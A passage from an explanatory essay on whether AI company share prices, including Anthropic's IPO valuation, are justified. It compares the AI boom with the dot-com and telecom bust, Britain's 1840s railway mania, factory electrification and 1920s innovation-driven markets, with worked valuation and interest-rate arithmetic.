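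| The company keeps 50% of sales | $390 billion | 6 | 2% |
| The company keeps 15% of sales | $1,300 billion | 19 | 8% |
| All three favourable | $200 billion | 3 | 1% |
| All three unfavourable | $2,700 billion | 40 | 16% |

In the most favourable case, Anthropic would need $200 billion of yearly sales by 2036, a level it reportedly hopes to reach by 2030. In the least favourable, it would need revenue equal to about a twelfth of today's US output. The rows in the table differ enough to support most positions on whether Anthropic is overvalued.

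The margin is the hardest number to judge. Nvidia keeps 56% of its sales as profit, and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google keep between 35% and 40% before interest and tax. Those companies have few rivals. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, and its customers can switch to OpenAI, Google or cheaper Chinese models. Assuming a 30% margin means assuming that Anthropic will be much better protected from competition than it is now.

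The calculation also leaves out new shares. Anthropic pays employees partly in stock and may need to raise more money for its compute commitments. If the number of shares grew by 2% a year, the company would have to be worth 22% more in 2036 to give today's buyer the same return. The revenue needed would then rise from $650 billion to about $790 billion. At the 3 December price, the revenue needed would be about $950 billion without any new shares.

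Benartzi and Puntoni, writing for the Wharton business school, use an example to show how sensitive valuations are to the timing, amount and risk of future value. An AI company that will produce $100 of value in five years is worth about $62 today if investors discount at 10% a year. If it instead takes ten years to produce $50, and the risk leads investors to discount at 20%, it is worth about $8.

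The lower value explains only part of the difference in price. Halving the value cuts the price by 50%, and the five-year delay cuts it by a further 38%. Doubling the discount rate cuts what remains by 58%. Two investors who agree on how useful AI will be, and when, can still reach very different prices because one thinks the investment is riskier.

Evidence on what firms gain from AI today does little to narrow the range. Benartzi and Puntoni compare a Wharton survey of about 800 executives, in which roughly 75% reported positive returns from generative AI, with an MIT study in which only 5% of firms could show an effect on their profits. They attribute the gap to different definitions of success. They conclude that AI is in the early stages of adoption and contrast it with tulips in the 1630s, which had little underlying value. Their conclusion rules out the most extreme kind of bubble,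 but in their example a technology that works can still be priced eight times too high.

Another approach works backwards from company spending rather than share prices. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology companies spent on capital expenditure in 2025, a figure forecast to roughly double in 2026. These companies would be risking bankruptcy if they did not expect profits to grow to match. Wachter and Wachter therefore calculate how large a productivity boom would justify the investment planned through 2027.

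Companies' investment in AI has an advantage over share prices as a guide to future earnings, because executives know their own order books and have committed money for years ahead. But it reflects what they expect only if they are investing for profit in the ordinary way. Some may instead be spending because they fear that a rival will win the whole market, in which case total investment could be too high even if each company's decision made sense.

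### Interest rates and expected growth

A share price that requires 4% of the wage bill doesn't show whether investors expect AI to transform the whole economy. Long-term interest rates might, because they should rise if people expect either great wealth or extinction. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) summarises this argument, which comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. People save so that they will have more later. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save now and would prefer to borrow, and someone who expects humanity to be extinct by then has no reason to save either. If many people thought this way, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to find lenders.

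Economists usually write the relationship as

r = ρ + θg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth rate they expect, and θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value to them as they get richer. Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 2. Expected growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 5%, and growth of 10% gives 21%. In a simple version of the model, a yearly risk of extinction adds to the rate directly, so a 5% risk adds about five points.

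Actual rates are far below this. Ten-year government bonds yielded nearly 5% in November, and part of that only compensates for inflation. Bond investors as a group clearly don't expect 10% growth over most of the next decade, but they could still expect AI to have a smaller effect. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues thought that even rapid AI progress would raise growth in 2050 by only about one percentage point. If investors agree, rates would rise by a point or two at most, and government borrowing or a change in inflation could easily hide that.

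The same formula weakens a common argument for buying shares, because explosive economic growth could lower the price of most companies relative to their profits. If θ is 2 and the economy grows by 2% a year, profits that grow at the same pace are worth about 33 times their current level (1 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)). At 10% growth they are worth only about nine times their current level, because the interest rate rises by more than the growth rate. AI companies would avoid this only if their profits grew much faster than the economy.

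Economists have also studied how interest rates change when AI news arrives, because these changes are easier to link to AI than the level of rates. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that yields on 10- to 30-year US government bonds fell after major AI models were released in 2023 and 2024, typically by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The theory predicts that yields will rise if a new model makes investors expect faster growth.

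Andrews and Farboodi first interpreted the falls as a sign that the releases had made investors less excited. The original version of their full paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), linked the falls to lower expected growth, or to a lower perceived chance of extreme outcomes such as extinction or an economy without scarcity. Investors may have been expecting even better models.

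The newer version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), makes that explanation harder to accept. It covers 30 releases by four developers from November 2022 to December 2025, and uses a crowdsourced forecast to classify each release as good or bad news about the pace of AI progress. Yields fell mainly around the good news and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole reason. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors may be taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

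It is unclear why good news about AI would lower interest rates. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post co-written by the finance researchers Howard Kung and James Paron, casts doubt on the idea that rates fell simply because investors expected slower growth. Other explanations are possible. Workers who fear for their jobs might save more. Income might shift to wealthy owners of AI, who save a larger share of it. Investors might also accept lower yields on government bonds because they expect faster growth to make the debt easier to repay.

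All three would fit an AI that transforms the economy, and so would the rising rates that the simple theory predicts. If both a rise and a fall can be evidence that investors expect transformation, interest rates are a poor test of that expectation. The sample is also small, and other economic news arrives in the same weeks. At most, the bond evidence shows that investors respond to AI releases as if they matter for the whole economy, and that few investors are betting on explosive growth within ten years.

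### Can a boom pay for useful things?

Investors lose money when share prices turn out to have been too high, but the high prices may still leave something valuable behind. The economists Ricardo Caballero, Emmanuel Farhi and Mohamad Hammour made a version of this argument in *Speculative Growth* (2006), a paper prompted by the American boom of the 1990s. In their model, an economy can have high share prices and heavy investment, or low prices and little investment, and either state can sustain itself.

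Suppose a data centre costs $100 to build and earns $8 a year after upkeep. If investors require a 10% return, it is worth $80 and nobody builds it. If they accept 7%, it is worth about $114 and is profitable to build. Now suppose that building many data centres makes the economy grow, people save part of the extra income, and those savings keep the required return at 7%. The high price was then justified, but only because enough people believed in it to start building.

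If investors lose that belief and go back to wanting a 10% annual return, the owner has paid $100 for a data centre now worth $80, and anyone who bought it at $114 has lost about 30%. The data centre still produces $8 of services a year, so society may end up with computing capacity that more cautious investors would not have paid for.

High share prices make AI investment cheaper to fund. Anthropic gave up about 5% of the company to raise $79 billion, more than the $70 billion of commitments due within 12 months. At half the share price, it would have given up about 11%. Private investors provided the money, and people who think AI is valuable but the shares are overpriced could reasonably welcome the result.

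The argument depends on growth making money easier to raise, which is not happening now. Caballero and colleagues say the extra funding can come from government surpluses, foreign savings or cheaper equipment. The US government is running a large deficit, the Federal Reserve is raising rates, and the largest cloud companies have moved from using their own profits to borrowing. Computing has become cheaper per operation, but the companies are spending far more on it in total. Without the extra funding, a loss of confidence can abruptly end the model's optimistic state.

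Debt also changes who bears the losses. If a company raised money by selling shares, a fall in their price hurts shareholders, who knew they were taking a risk. But if it borrowed, its failure can also hurt banks, insurers and pension funds, which may then lend less to everyone else. The more companies borrow to build, the more of the losses from a crash can fall on people other than overconfident investors. Croucher similarly thinks the November sell-off could do much deeper damage if a valuation problem becomes a credit problem.

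The assets the boom leaves behind also have to last until somebody needs them. Railways and fibre-optic cable could stay usable for decades until customers came, but about two-thirds of Alphabet's infrastructure spending goes on equipment that lasts only about six years. If demand for AI arrived five years later than investors expect, the buildings and power lines would still be useful, but most of the chips would be close to worn out or obsolete, and somebody would have to buy replacements.

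## The dot-com and telecom boom, 1995 to 2004

Much of the fibre-optic cable that outlasted its first investors was laid in the late 1990s, when share prices were soaring for internet companies, known as dot-coms, and for the telecom companies that carried internet traffic. People often compare AI with this boom because the internet changed the economy, but investors who bought technology shares near the peak typically lost most of their money.

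### Share prices and productivity

The Nasdaq Composite index covers the exchange where many young American technology companies trade. Pastor and Veronesi (2004) note in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* that the index stood at 1,114 in August 1996, closed at a record 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and was back at 1,114 in October 2002, 78% below its peak. It did not close above the 2000 record until April 2015.

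The table shows the index alongside labour productivity growth in US businesses outside farming. The growth figures up to 2006 come from *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007), and the last one comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Period | Productivity growth, per year | Nasdaq at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 to 1995 | 1.5% | 1,052 |
| 1995 to 2000 | 2.5% | 2,471 |
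| 2000 to 2006 | 2.9% | 2,415 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% | 8,973 |

Productivity grew fastest after the crash, in years when the Nasdaq showed little net change. The index then more than tripled between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, while productivity growth fell back to its pre-boom rate. *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023* (Gordon and Sayed, 2024) describes the 2010s as the slowest decade for productivity growth in US history.

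Growth averaged 2.9% from 2000 to 2006, but it had weakened considerably by early 2007, when Oliner and colleagues were writing. Growth in the years right after the crash was therefore faster than 2.9%. A Cato Institute volume on the slowdown also dates the end of the fast period to the mid-2000s.

By 2006 output per hour was about 14% higher than it would have been had it kept growing at its 1973 to 1995 pace. That gain is twice what Aghion and Bunel expect from AI over ten years, yet people who had bought the Nasdaq at its peak still lost money. Whether AI shares stay high or crash is therefore weak evidence of how much AI raises productivity.

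### Where the productivity came from

Economists usually answer this with growth accounting. If one type of equipment earns 4% of all income, and firms have 25% more of it per hour of work each year, it adds one percentage point to annual growth (0.04 × 25%). Researchers make the same calculation for other equipment and for workers' skills, and the growth left over is total factor productivity (TFP).

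Oliner and colleagues used prices to estimate TFP for computer and chip makers. If a chip's price falls much faster than its production cost used to fall, its makers have probably become more productive. Some of the fall in chip prices in the late 1990s came from thinner profit margins, so the method may overstate chipmakers' productivity gains.

| Contribution to growth, in percentage points a year | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
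|---|---|---|---|
| Using more computers, software and communications equipment | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| Higher TFP in making them | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Higher TFP in the rest of the economy | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Total | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |

Information technology explains the whole acceleration in the late 1990s. Annual growth rose by 1.04 percentage points, and the contribution from making and using the equipment rose by 1.10. Chipmakers accounted for the largest share of the gain from production. Among the industries that bought the equipment, retail and wholesale trade stood out, because computers let them track stock and deliveries far more closely. Oliner and colleagues cite Walmart's supply chain as an example of the costly reorganisation that came with the equipment. They also report that Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh reached very similar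 conclusions using a broader measure that includes the services of homes and household goods.

Businesses cut their investment in the equipment sharply in 2001. Its contribution to productivity growth shrank after 2000 but stayed above its pre-1995 level. Productivity growth still rose, because TFP growth in the rest of the economy more than tripled.

A delayed benefit from the computers of the 1990s, as in the productivity J-curve, does not appear to be the main reason for productivity growth after 2000. If it were, the industries that had invested most should have gained most, but Oliner and colleagues found that the link between an industry's computers and its productivity, present in the 1990s, disappeared after 2000. When they added estimates of the hidden investment in reorganisation, productivity growth also looked stronger in the late 1990s and weaker after 2000.

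The evidence favours cost-cutting as an explanation for the productivity gains of the early 2000s. The industries whose profits fell most between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to have the largest gains. A firm that is losing money can raise output per hour by laying people off and getting by with fewer workers, but it can't do that every year.

Information technology accounts for more than half of the acceleration in productivity growth from 1995 to 2006, and most of that contribution came before the crash, so the internet did not deliver its gains only after the speculators had gone. People could make the same mistake about AI. If AI spending collapsed and firms cut staff to restore their profits, productivity would probably jump, and some people would attribute the jump to AI.

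### Why prices went so high

Economists still disagree about whether prices in early 2000 were irrational. In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson studied about 400 companies whose business was purely on the internet. Their shares returned over 1,000% in the two years to February 2000, when they made up 6% of the value of all listed US companies. The shares had lost all of those gains by the end of that year.

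Ofek and Richardson argue that optimists set the prices because pessimists could not act on their views. An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Short selling works only if somebody will lend the shares. Lock-up agreements stopped employees and early investors, who owned most of each company, from selling any shares for some months after the IPO.

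Suppose a company has 50 shares and sells 10 of them to the public. Optimists have $1,000 to spend, so the price can reach $100. When the lock-up ends and the other 40 shares come on to the market, the same $1,000 is spread across 50 shares, and the price can fall to $20 even if nobody has changed their mind about the company.

Ofek and Richardson found several signs that short sellers could not easily bet more against internet shares. Short sellers earn interest on the cash they leave as a deposit, and the rate drops when shares are hard to borrow. In February 2000 it averaged 4.3% for internet shares and 5.4% for others. An investor can copy a share with a combination of options. After trading costs, the share was more expensive than the copy in 36% of cases for internet companies, against 24% for others. Short sellers would normally close such a price difference. Institutions such as pension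 funds owned a median of 26% of the shares in internet companies, against 40% elsewhere, so private investors probably had more influence on the price of internet shares.

Insiders sold when lock-ups ended, and the typical internet share lost nearly 9% relative to other internet shares over the ten trading days before expiry and the ten after. For expiries before the crash, Ofek and Richardson put the total effect over six months at about a third of the share price. Most of that third reflects the end of earlier outperformance rather than a fall. The shares had been beating the internet index by 0.23% a day before the lock-up ended, and afterwards they only kept pace with it.

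By the summer of 2000, expired lock-ups had released almost $300 billion of internet shares, and the internet index had fallen from 1,030 to 430 in March and April. The timing fits the theory that lock-up expiries helped cause the crash, but it also fits other explanations. Companies rush to sell shares when prices are high, so a wave of expiries follows any boom by a few months.

Anthropic may be a better test. At the IPO price, the shares it did not sell to the public are worth about $1.4 trillion, nearly five times the value of all the internet shares released by the summer of 2000. Some of Anthropic's shareholders, such as Google and Amazon, may not want to sell.

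Pastor and Veronesi object that Ofek and Richardson never show that limits on short selling were enough to explain such high prices. They attribute the prices to uncertainty, arguing that a company's shares are worth more when investors don't know whether it will fail or become the next Microsoft. Suppose a company will pay $1 per share next year, the payment will grow by 5% a year after that, and investors want a 10% return. The share is worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $20. Now suppose growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Average growth is still 5%, but the share is worth $11 in the bad case and $100 in the good one, an average of about $56.

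Many technology companies paid nothing to shareholders, so Pastor and Veronesi used the ratio of a company's market value to its book value, which is the owners' stake as recorded in its accounts. The Nasdaq's ratio was 8.55 at the peak. They considered a case where Nasdaq companies would earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than older companies did, for an expected 20 years. If that extra return is certain, the model gives a ratio of 4.9. If it has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the ratio rises to 7.4, and a standard deviation of 3.4 points matches the actual ratio.

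To judge whether 3.4 points of uncertainty was reasonable, they calculated how volatile it would make the index, and the model gave about 47% a year. The Nasdaq's actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and averaged 47% over the year, so the same level of uncertainty accounts for both the high prices and the large swings. This match is their best evidence, although share prices driven by changing moods would also swing a lot.

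Pastor and Veronesi's valuation method depends heavily on the best possible outcomes. In their introductory example, investors want a 20% return and pay 50 times next year's dividend. That price requires growth of 18% if investors know the growth rate, but an average of only about 13% if they are unsure of it. When they are unsure, the formula draws roughly two-thirds of the price from the best tenth of possible outcomes, so a small error about how likely those outcomes are would change the price enormously. The fuller model limits this problem by assuming that competition eventually arrives, but it still could not comfortably explain every company's price. With the assumptions that worked for Cisco and Yahoo, Amazon's price implied volatility of 147% a year, which they considered implausible.

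The two explanations can both be partly right, since people who are very unsure about a company are also likely to disagree about it. Under both, price ratios should fall as the facts come in. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the uncertainty argument to AI and expects the price ratios of AI shares to fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer, but does not predict when the boom will end or whether it will end badly. A ratio can fall because profit rises or because the price drops, and Nvidia's has fallen for both reasons.

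### How many companies survived

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, found that 48% of the internet firms they studied survived to 2004, although the popular memory is that nearly all dot-coms failed. They started with 1,142 ventures that had sent business plans to a single venture capital fund, and kept the 788 internet firms that had got as far as a website with something to sell. They counted 57 firms that others had bought as survivors, and the share falls to about 41% if those are counted as failures.

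Either figure is respectable for a new industry. Dot-coms closed about as fast as, or more slowly than, early makers of cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. They did worse, but not catastrophically worse, than new manufacturers in general, about two-thirds of which last five years.

Investors did much worse than the companies. Goldfarb and colleagues blame a strategy known as "Get Big Fast", which was based on the belief that the first company to reach a large scale would dominate its market. Each venture capitalist could see which companies the others were backing but not what the other investors knew. After enough large bets in a row, it seemed sensible to assume that the others had good reasons, and nobody found out whether the strategy worked until early 2000. Investors committed $15.1 billion to internet venture funds in the last quarter of 1999 and $283 million in the third quarter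 of 2001.

Firms that had raised more private money were no more likely to survive. Goldfarb and colleagues suspect that the belief in scale kept small rivals from starting, which would explain why those that did start lasted fairly well. This remains a guess, because nobody can count companies that were never founded. AI developers are also spending on the assumption that scale will protect them, and they have not yet had to show that it does.

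Buying early also mattered. Hendershott, cited by Goldfarb and colleagues, found that a dollar of venture capital put into dot-coms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all the gain came from a handful of investments made between 1995 and 1997.

### Amazon and Cisco after the peak

Amazon's shares closed at a peak of about $107 in December 1999, when the company was worth roughly 22 times that year's revenue. By the autumn of 2001 they had fallen about 94%, to less than $6. Amazon made its first full-year profit in 2003, but its shares did not pass their 1999 peak until October 2009. Revenue grew from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $24.5 billion in 2009, so an investor who bought at the peak and correctly forecast that growth would still have earned nothing for almost ten years.

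At the end of 2019, Amazon's shares were worth about 17 times their 1999 peak, a return of around 15% a year. So the peak price was not too high, at least for an investor who had picked Amazon from hundreds of candidates and held the shares through a 94% loss.

It was hard to pick the stocks that would do well. Of twelve companies, Pastor and Veronesi found the prices of Amazon and one other the most difficult to justify. They found Cisco's price plausible. Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, remained large and profitable, but its shares took until December 2025 to regain their March 2000 peak.

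Anthropic's IPO price was a similar multiple of its revenue. A software company can keep far more of each sale than a retailer, so Anthropic needs less growth than Amazon did. But Amazon's case suggests that a ten-year wait is normal for a company that succeeds.

### The telecom bust

The dot-coms mostly wasted shareholders' money, but the telecom companies had borrowed much of the money they spent, and their collapse did more damage. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the telecom boom, which began in 1997, to changes in technology and regulation that made forecasts of the industry's future highly uncertain and, as it turned out, highly inaccurate.

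The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to new competitors. Digging the trench is the expensive part of laying cable, so companies put in far more strands of glass fibre than they needed. New equipment at each end could then multiply the capacity of every strand by sending many colours of light down it, each carrying its own traffic.

Demand could not keep up with the network capacity being built. People in the industry repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles yearly grows to eight times its original size, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows to nearly 2,000 times. A company that planned for the faster rate would have built about 250 times as much capacity as it needed.

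Rivals also built networks side by side. Gerena, writing for the Richmond Fed, quotes a consultant who remembers companies in Washington "laying fiber next to what was put there last month". The mayor eventually ordered a pause in the digging.

Noam (2006) puts the telecom industry's debt worldwide at over $1 trillion and the fall in its share value at $4 trillion. Capital investment halved, equipment makers collapsed and research declined sharply. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July after an accounting fraud, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. The industry stabilised in 2004, though Noam expected booms and busts to become a regular pattern.

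The networks mostly stayed in use under new owners. According to Caslon, an Australian research site, investors had put around $6 billion into Iridium, a satellite telephone company that filed for bankruptcy within a year of its launch. Private investors bought it for $25 million. To earn 10% a year, the original investors needed $600 million annually from the satellites, and the new owners needed $2.5 million. The service could therefore survive with a small fraction of the customers its founders had planned for, and the satellites kept working for almost two decades. A Singapore company took control of Global Crossing's network for $250 million, and Google later bought unused fibre to connect its data centres.

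### How AI compares

| | Dot-com and telecom boom | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | Large at suppliers such as Cisco, absent at most dot-coms | Large at Nvidia and the cloud companies, absent at OpenAI |
| Debt | Over $1 trillion in telecoms worldwide | More than $680 billion issued from January to October |
| Use of capacity | Most new long-distance fibre carried nothing | Shortage of compute |
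| Life of the assets | Decades for cable | About six years for chips |

At the end of 1999, Nasdaq companies as a whole were earning about 10% a year on their book value. People who think AI shares are safe often say that the dot-coms had no profits, but that is true of the famous failures, not of the Nasdaq as a whole. The two booms differ more clearly in share prices relative to earnings. Cisco's shares cost more than 100 times its yearly earnings at the peak, while Nvidia's cost about 14 times. The risk for Nvidia is that its profits won't last.

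The telecom suppliers Lucent and Nortel lent their customers money to buy equipment, reported the sales, and lost both the loans and the sales when the customers failed. Nvidia takes a similar risk when it invests in companies that buy its chips. Its largest customers are much stronger, though, because they have profitable older businesses, which many of the new telecom companies lacked.

OpenAI looks more like a dot-com. In the third quarter it lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales, whereas Amazon lost about 44 cents in the year its shares peaked.

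The debts are harder to compare. In 2002, $1 trillion was about 9% of US output. The same share today would be about $3 trillion, close to the commitments that the Federal Reserve counted at seven companies. But much of those commitments is future rent and orders, not borrowed money, and a bust would probably cut the big cloud companies' profits without bankrupting them. The smaller firms that borrow to build data centres for them, and the smaller firms' lenders, are in a position more like that of the telecom companies.

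The two booms differ most today in capacity. Telecom companies built for traffic that did not exist, while AI developers have paid extra for compute at short notice. But a shortage now is only weak evidence about 2030, when everything on order will have arrived. Better chips and algorithms could also turn a shortage into a surplus, as the new equipment did with fibre. Cheaper AI would attract more use, but internet traffic also grew very fast after 2000 and still took years to fill the cables.

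Because chips are short-lived, they leave little of lasting use, but a glut of them would also clear sooner. Suppose an industry has 150 units of capacity and customers for 100, demand stays flat and nobody builds any more. If the assets last six years, 25 units wear out each year and the surplus is gone in two years. If they last 30 years, only five units wear out each year and the surplus takes ten years to clear. Prices for compute could therefore recover from a glut much faster than prices for fibre did.

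## Railways, electricity and who gained from earlier technologies

Like the internet, railways and electricity transformed economies and had stock market booms, but profits, productivity gains and share price rises did not come in the same order in each case.

### The railway boom of the 1840s

In 1843 just over 40 companies ran Britain's railways, with an average of 36 miles of track each. Traffic was growing and companies were raising their dividends. Share prices doubled between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, according to the website *Railway Mania*, and investors could pay in instalments. Someone who had paid the first £2 of a £20 share doubled her money if the price rose by 10%, but she still owed the other £18 whenever the company needed it to build the line.

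By that autumn, promoters were seeking Parliament's approval for an estimated 1,263 new railways, as Campbell and Turner (2015) report in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* The best-known index of railway shares fell 64%, from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 four and a half years later, according to Odlyzko (2012) in *The Railway Mania*. Companies kept building as prices fell, and railway construction came to 6.7% of British GDP in 1847. By comparison, the four biggest builders of data centres plan to spend about 2.2% of US output this year.

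The table uses Odlyzko's yearly figures. Total revenue is miles in service multiplied by revenue per mile, and the last column shows revenue before running costs.

| Year | Miles in service | Revenue per mile | Total revenue | Revenue as a share of construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8 million | 9.9% |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3 million | 9.1% |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £2,100 | £12.6 million | 6.0% |
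| 1851 | 6,890 | £2,220 | £15.3 million | 6.3% |

Total railway revenue rose by 43% between 1845 and 1849, while railway shares lost 64% of their value. People who had expected railways to grow were right, but the revenue was spread over more than twice as much track. Promoters had told investors that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines cost 50–100% more than promised and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Investors who expected £10 of yearly revenue for every £100 spent therefore got between £2.50 and £5.

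Railway dividends rose from 4.7% of the shares' face value in 1843 to 7.0% in 1847. They fell to 2.7% by the end of 1850 and were still well below their old level in 1870. Share prices began falling about two years before dividends did, because investors could see how many competing lines were coming. Accounting also helped keep dividends up. A company with 250 miles of working track could count the revenue from all of it but pay dividends on the shares for only 150, because investors in a new branch usually got nothing until the whole branch opened. Odlyzko thinks such practices hid the poor returns for a while. He does not think fraud caused the poor returns, although George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, certainly committed it.

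Campbell and Turner compare the position of the established companies that joined in to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two railways each earn £100,000 a year. A branch line loses £20,000 a year but takes £30,000 of business from the other company. If only one builds, it earns £110,000 and its rival earns £70,000. If both build, each earns £80,000. Each company earns more by building, whether or not the other does, but when both build they earn £40,000 less in total than if neither had.

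The London and South Western company's route to Southampton shows the threat from competitors. In 1843 nobody could make any part of that 80-mile journey on another company's trains. By 1850 passengers could take the rival Great Western for the first 56 miles, which made the whole journey only about eight miles longer. Across the network, the proportion of track sections with no alternative route fell from 67% to 29%. Campbell and Turner calculated that the established companies would have faced even more competition if they had not expanded. They also found that larger companies earned better returns on capital in 1850, although they could check this for only 17 companies. Some data centre builders may also be expanding to defend themselves against competitors, and if so, their spending is poor evidence of how much profit they expect.

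Passengers gained from Britain's railway mania. Their numbers grew by 180% during the 1840s while their total spending on fares grew by only 109%, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less. Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the mania benefited the British economy as a whole.

Historians disagree about whether investors should have known better. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) argues that reliable figures available at the time showed that demand for the new lines would be too low. Another theory is that a new technology's risks spread to the whole economy as more people adopt it, so investors reasonably demand a higher return and prices fall. Campbell and Turner (2010) tested this theory on daily railway share prices in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'* and found little support for it.

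Booms in the same technology could end differently. Britain's earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, was wildly speculative and corrupt but paid investors well. Another, in the 1860s, ruined many investors and left a large but inefficient network, according to Odlyzko.

### Rebuilding factories around electric motors

Around 1900, steam drove about 80% of the machinery in American factories. By 1929, 45 years after factories first used electric motors, those motors drove about 78% of it (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

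In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long metal shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many owners at first used electricity to turn the same shafts in sections, with one motor for each group of machines. This "group drive" left the factory's layout much as it was. The big gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why unit drive made such a difference. Without heavy overhead shafts, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings. Managers could put machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant faster and with less backtracking. They could also rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

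Owners waited mainly because their old factories still worked. Suppose goods cost $10 each to make in an old steam plant that the owner has already paid for. In a new electric plant, they cost $8 each to make, plus $3 for the building and machines. The owner keeps the old plant because $10 is less than $11. Someone building from scratch would choose electricity, since goods from a new steam plant would cost $13 each. Electric factories therefore spread quickly only when firms were building many new plants, as they were in the 1920s.

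The effect on productivity was then large. Total factor productivity in US manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "yeast" growth, which lifts all industries, and "mushroom" growth, which appears in scattered places. Growth in the 1920s was the yeast kind. Recent US growth looks more like the mushroom kind, because it has come from a minority of the economy.

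Motors were only one cause. Utilities had made electricity much cheaper, and the United States had ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year before 1914. Hourly pay in industry, relative to general prices, was 50–70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. David and Wright attribute this rise mainly to the shortage of immigrants, so the 1920s are weak evidence that electricity by itself raised wages. But output per worker and output per dollar of machinery rose together, which suggests that the new factories also made better use of their workers. If firms had simply replaced people with machines, output per worker should have risen most where output per dollar of machinery did worst.

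David has defended the comparison between electric motors and computers against critics who think the two spread in quite different ways. The comparison is useful for AI mainly because it shows what caused the delay. A company can start using a model in an afternoon but may take years to reorganise code review, training and responsibility for mistakes. Procedures are easier to replace than factory buildings, though, so I don't expect AI to need 45 years.

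### Patents and share prices in the 1920s

The American share boom peaked in 1929, after ten years of fast productivity growth, whereas railway shares had peaked before companies built most of the track.

*Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (Nicholas, 2008) studies how the stock market valued companies' patents between 1910 and 1939. Investors valued patents much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and responded to the quality of the inventions. Nicholas concludes that innovation was an important cause of the 1920s stock market boom. The crash did not significantly change the value of patents and other knowledge relative to factories and machines. If the boom had been mostly hype about inventions, one would expect patents to have lost much more value than factories and machines did.

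*The New York Stock Market in the 1920s and 1930s* found signs of a fad in share prices, which moved together more than the companies' shared prospects could justify. Both findings can be right, because investors may have ranked companies sensibly and still paid too much for all of them. Comparing patents with machinery would not detect that. Inventive companies kept obtaining influential patents after the crash, but for most of the 1930s their shares did no better than those of less inventive companies, so investors who had correctly picked the innovators gained little from it.

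Investors seem to misjudge individual companies too. *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022), a study of more than a million patents, found that during bubbles an innovation raises its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justify. Competitors' share prices hardly move, although their profits suffer. Suppose an invention is worth $10 million to one company and costs its rival $6 million, so the industry gains $4 million. Investors would raise the first company's value by $14 million and leave the rival's unchanged, so the industry's value would rise by 3.5 times the actual gain.

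Haddad and colleagues propose that an industry can be overvalued because investors disagree about which companies will succeed. Each company's shareholders think theirs will win, so the companies' combined valuation is more than the industry can earn. Now that Anthropic is on the stock market, anyone can check whether its shares fall when a competitor releases a better model.

### How much innovators keep

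In the bookkeeping example, the AI company kept less than 5% of the benefit it created. In a 2004 paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators across the US economy kept about 2.2% of the benefit they created from 1948 to 2001. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the work to separate industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction.

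He reasoned that if innovators kept much of what they saved the economy, profits would rise strongly whenever productivity grew quickly. The link was weak in the US data, which implied that innovators kept about 7% of the savings at first. He also assumed that this share shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up.

Suppose an invention saves $100 a year for ever. At a 10% discount rate, the saving is worth $100 ÷ 0.10, or $1,000. The inventor keeps $7 in the first year, and this amount falls by 20% a year, so the inventor's share is worth $7 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20), or about $23. That is 2.3% of the total, close to Nordhaus's figure. The same formula gives the larger share that a company with few rivals could keep.

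| Share kept in the first year | Yearly loss of that share | Share kept over the invention's life |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.3% |
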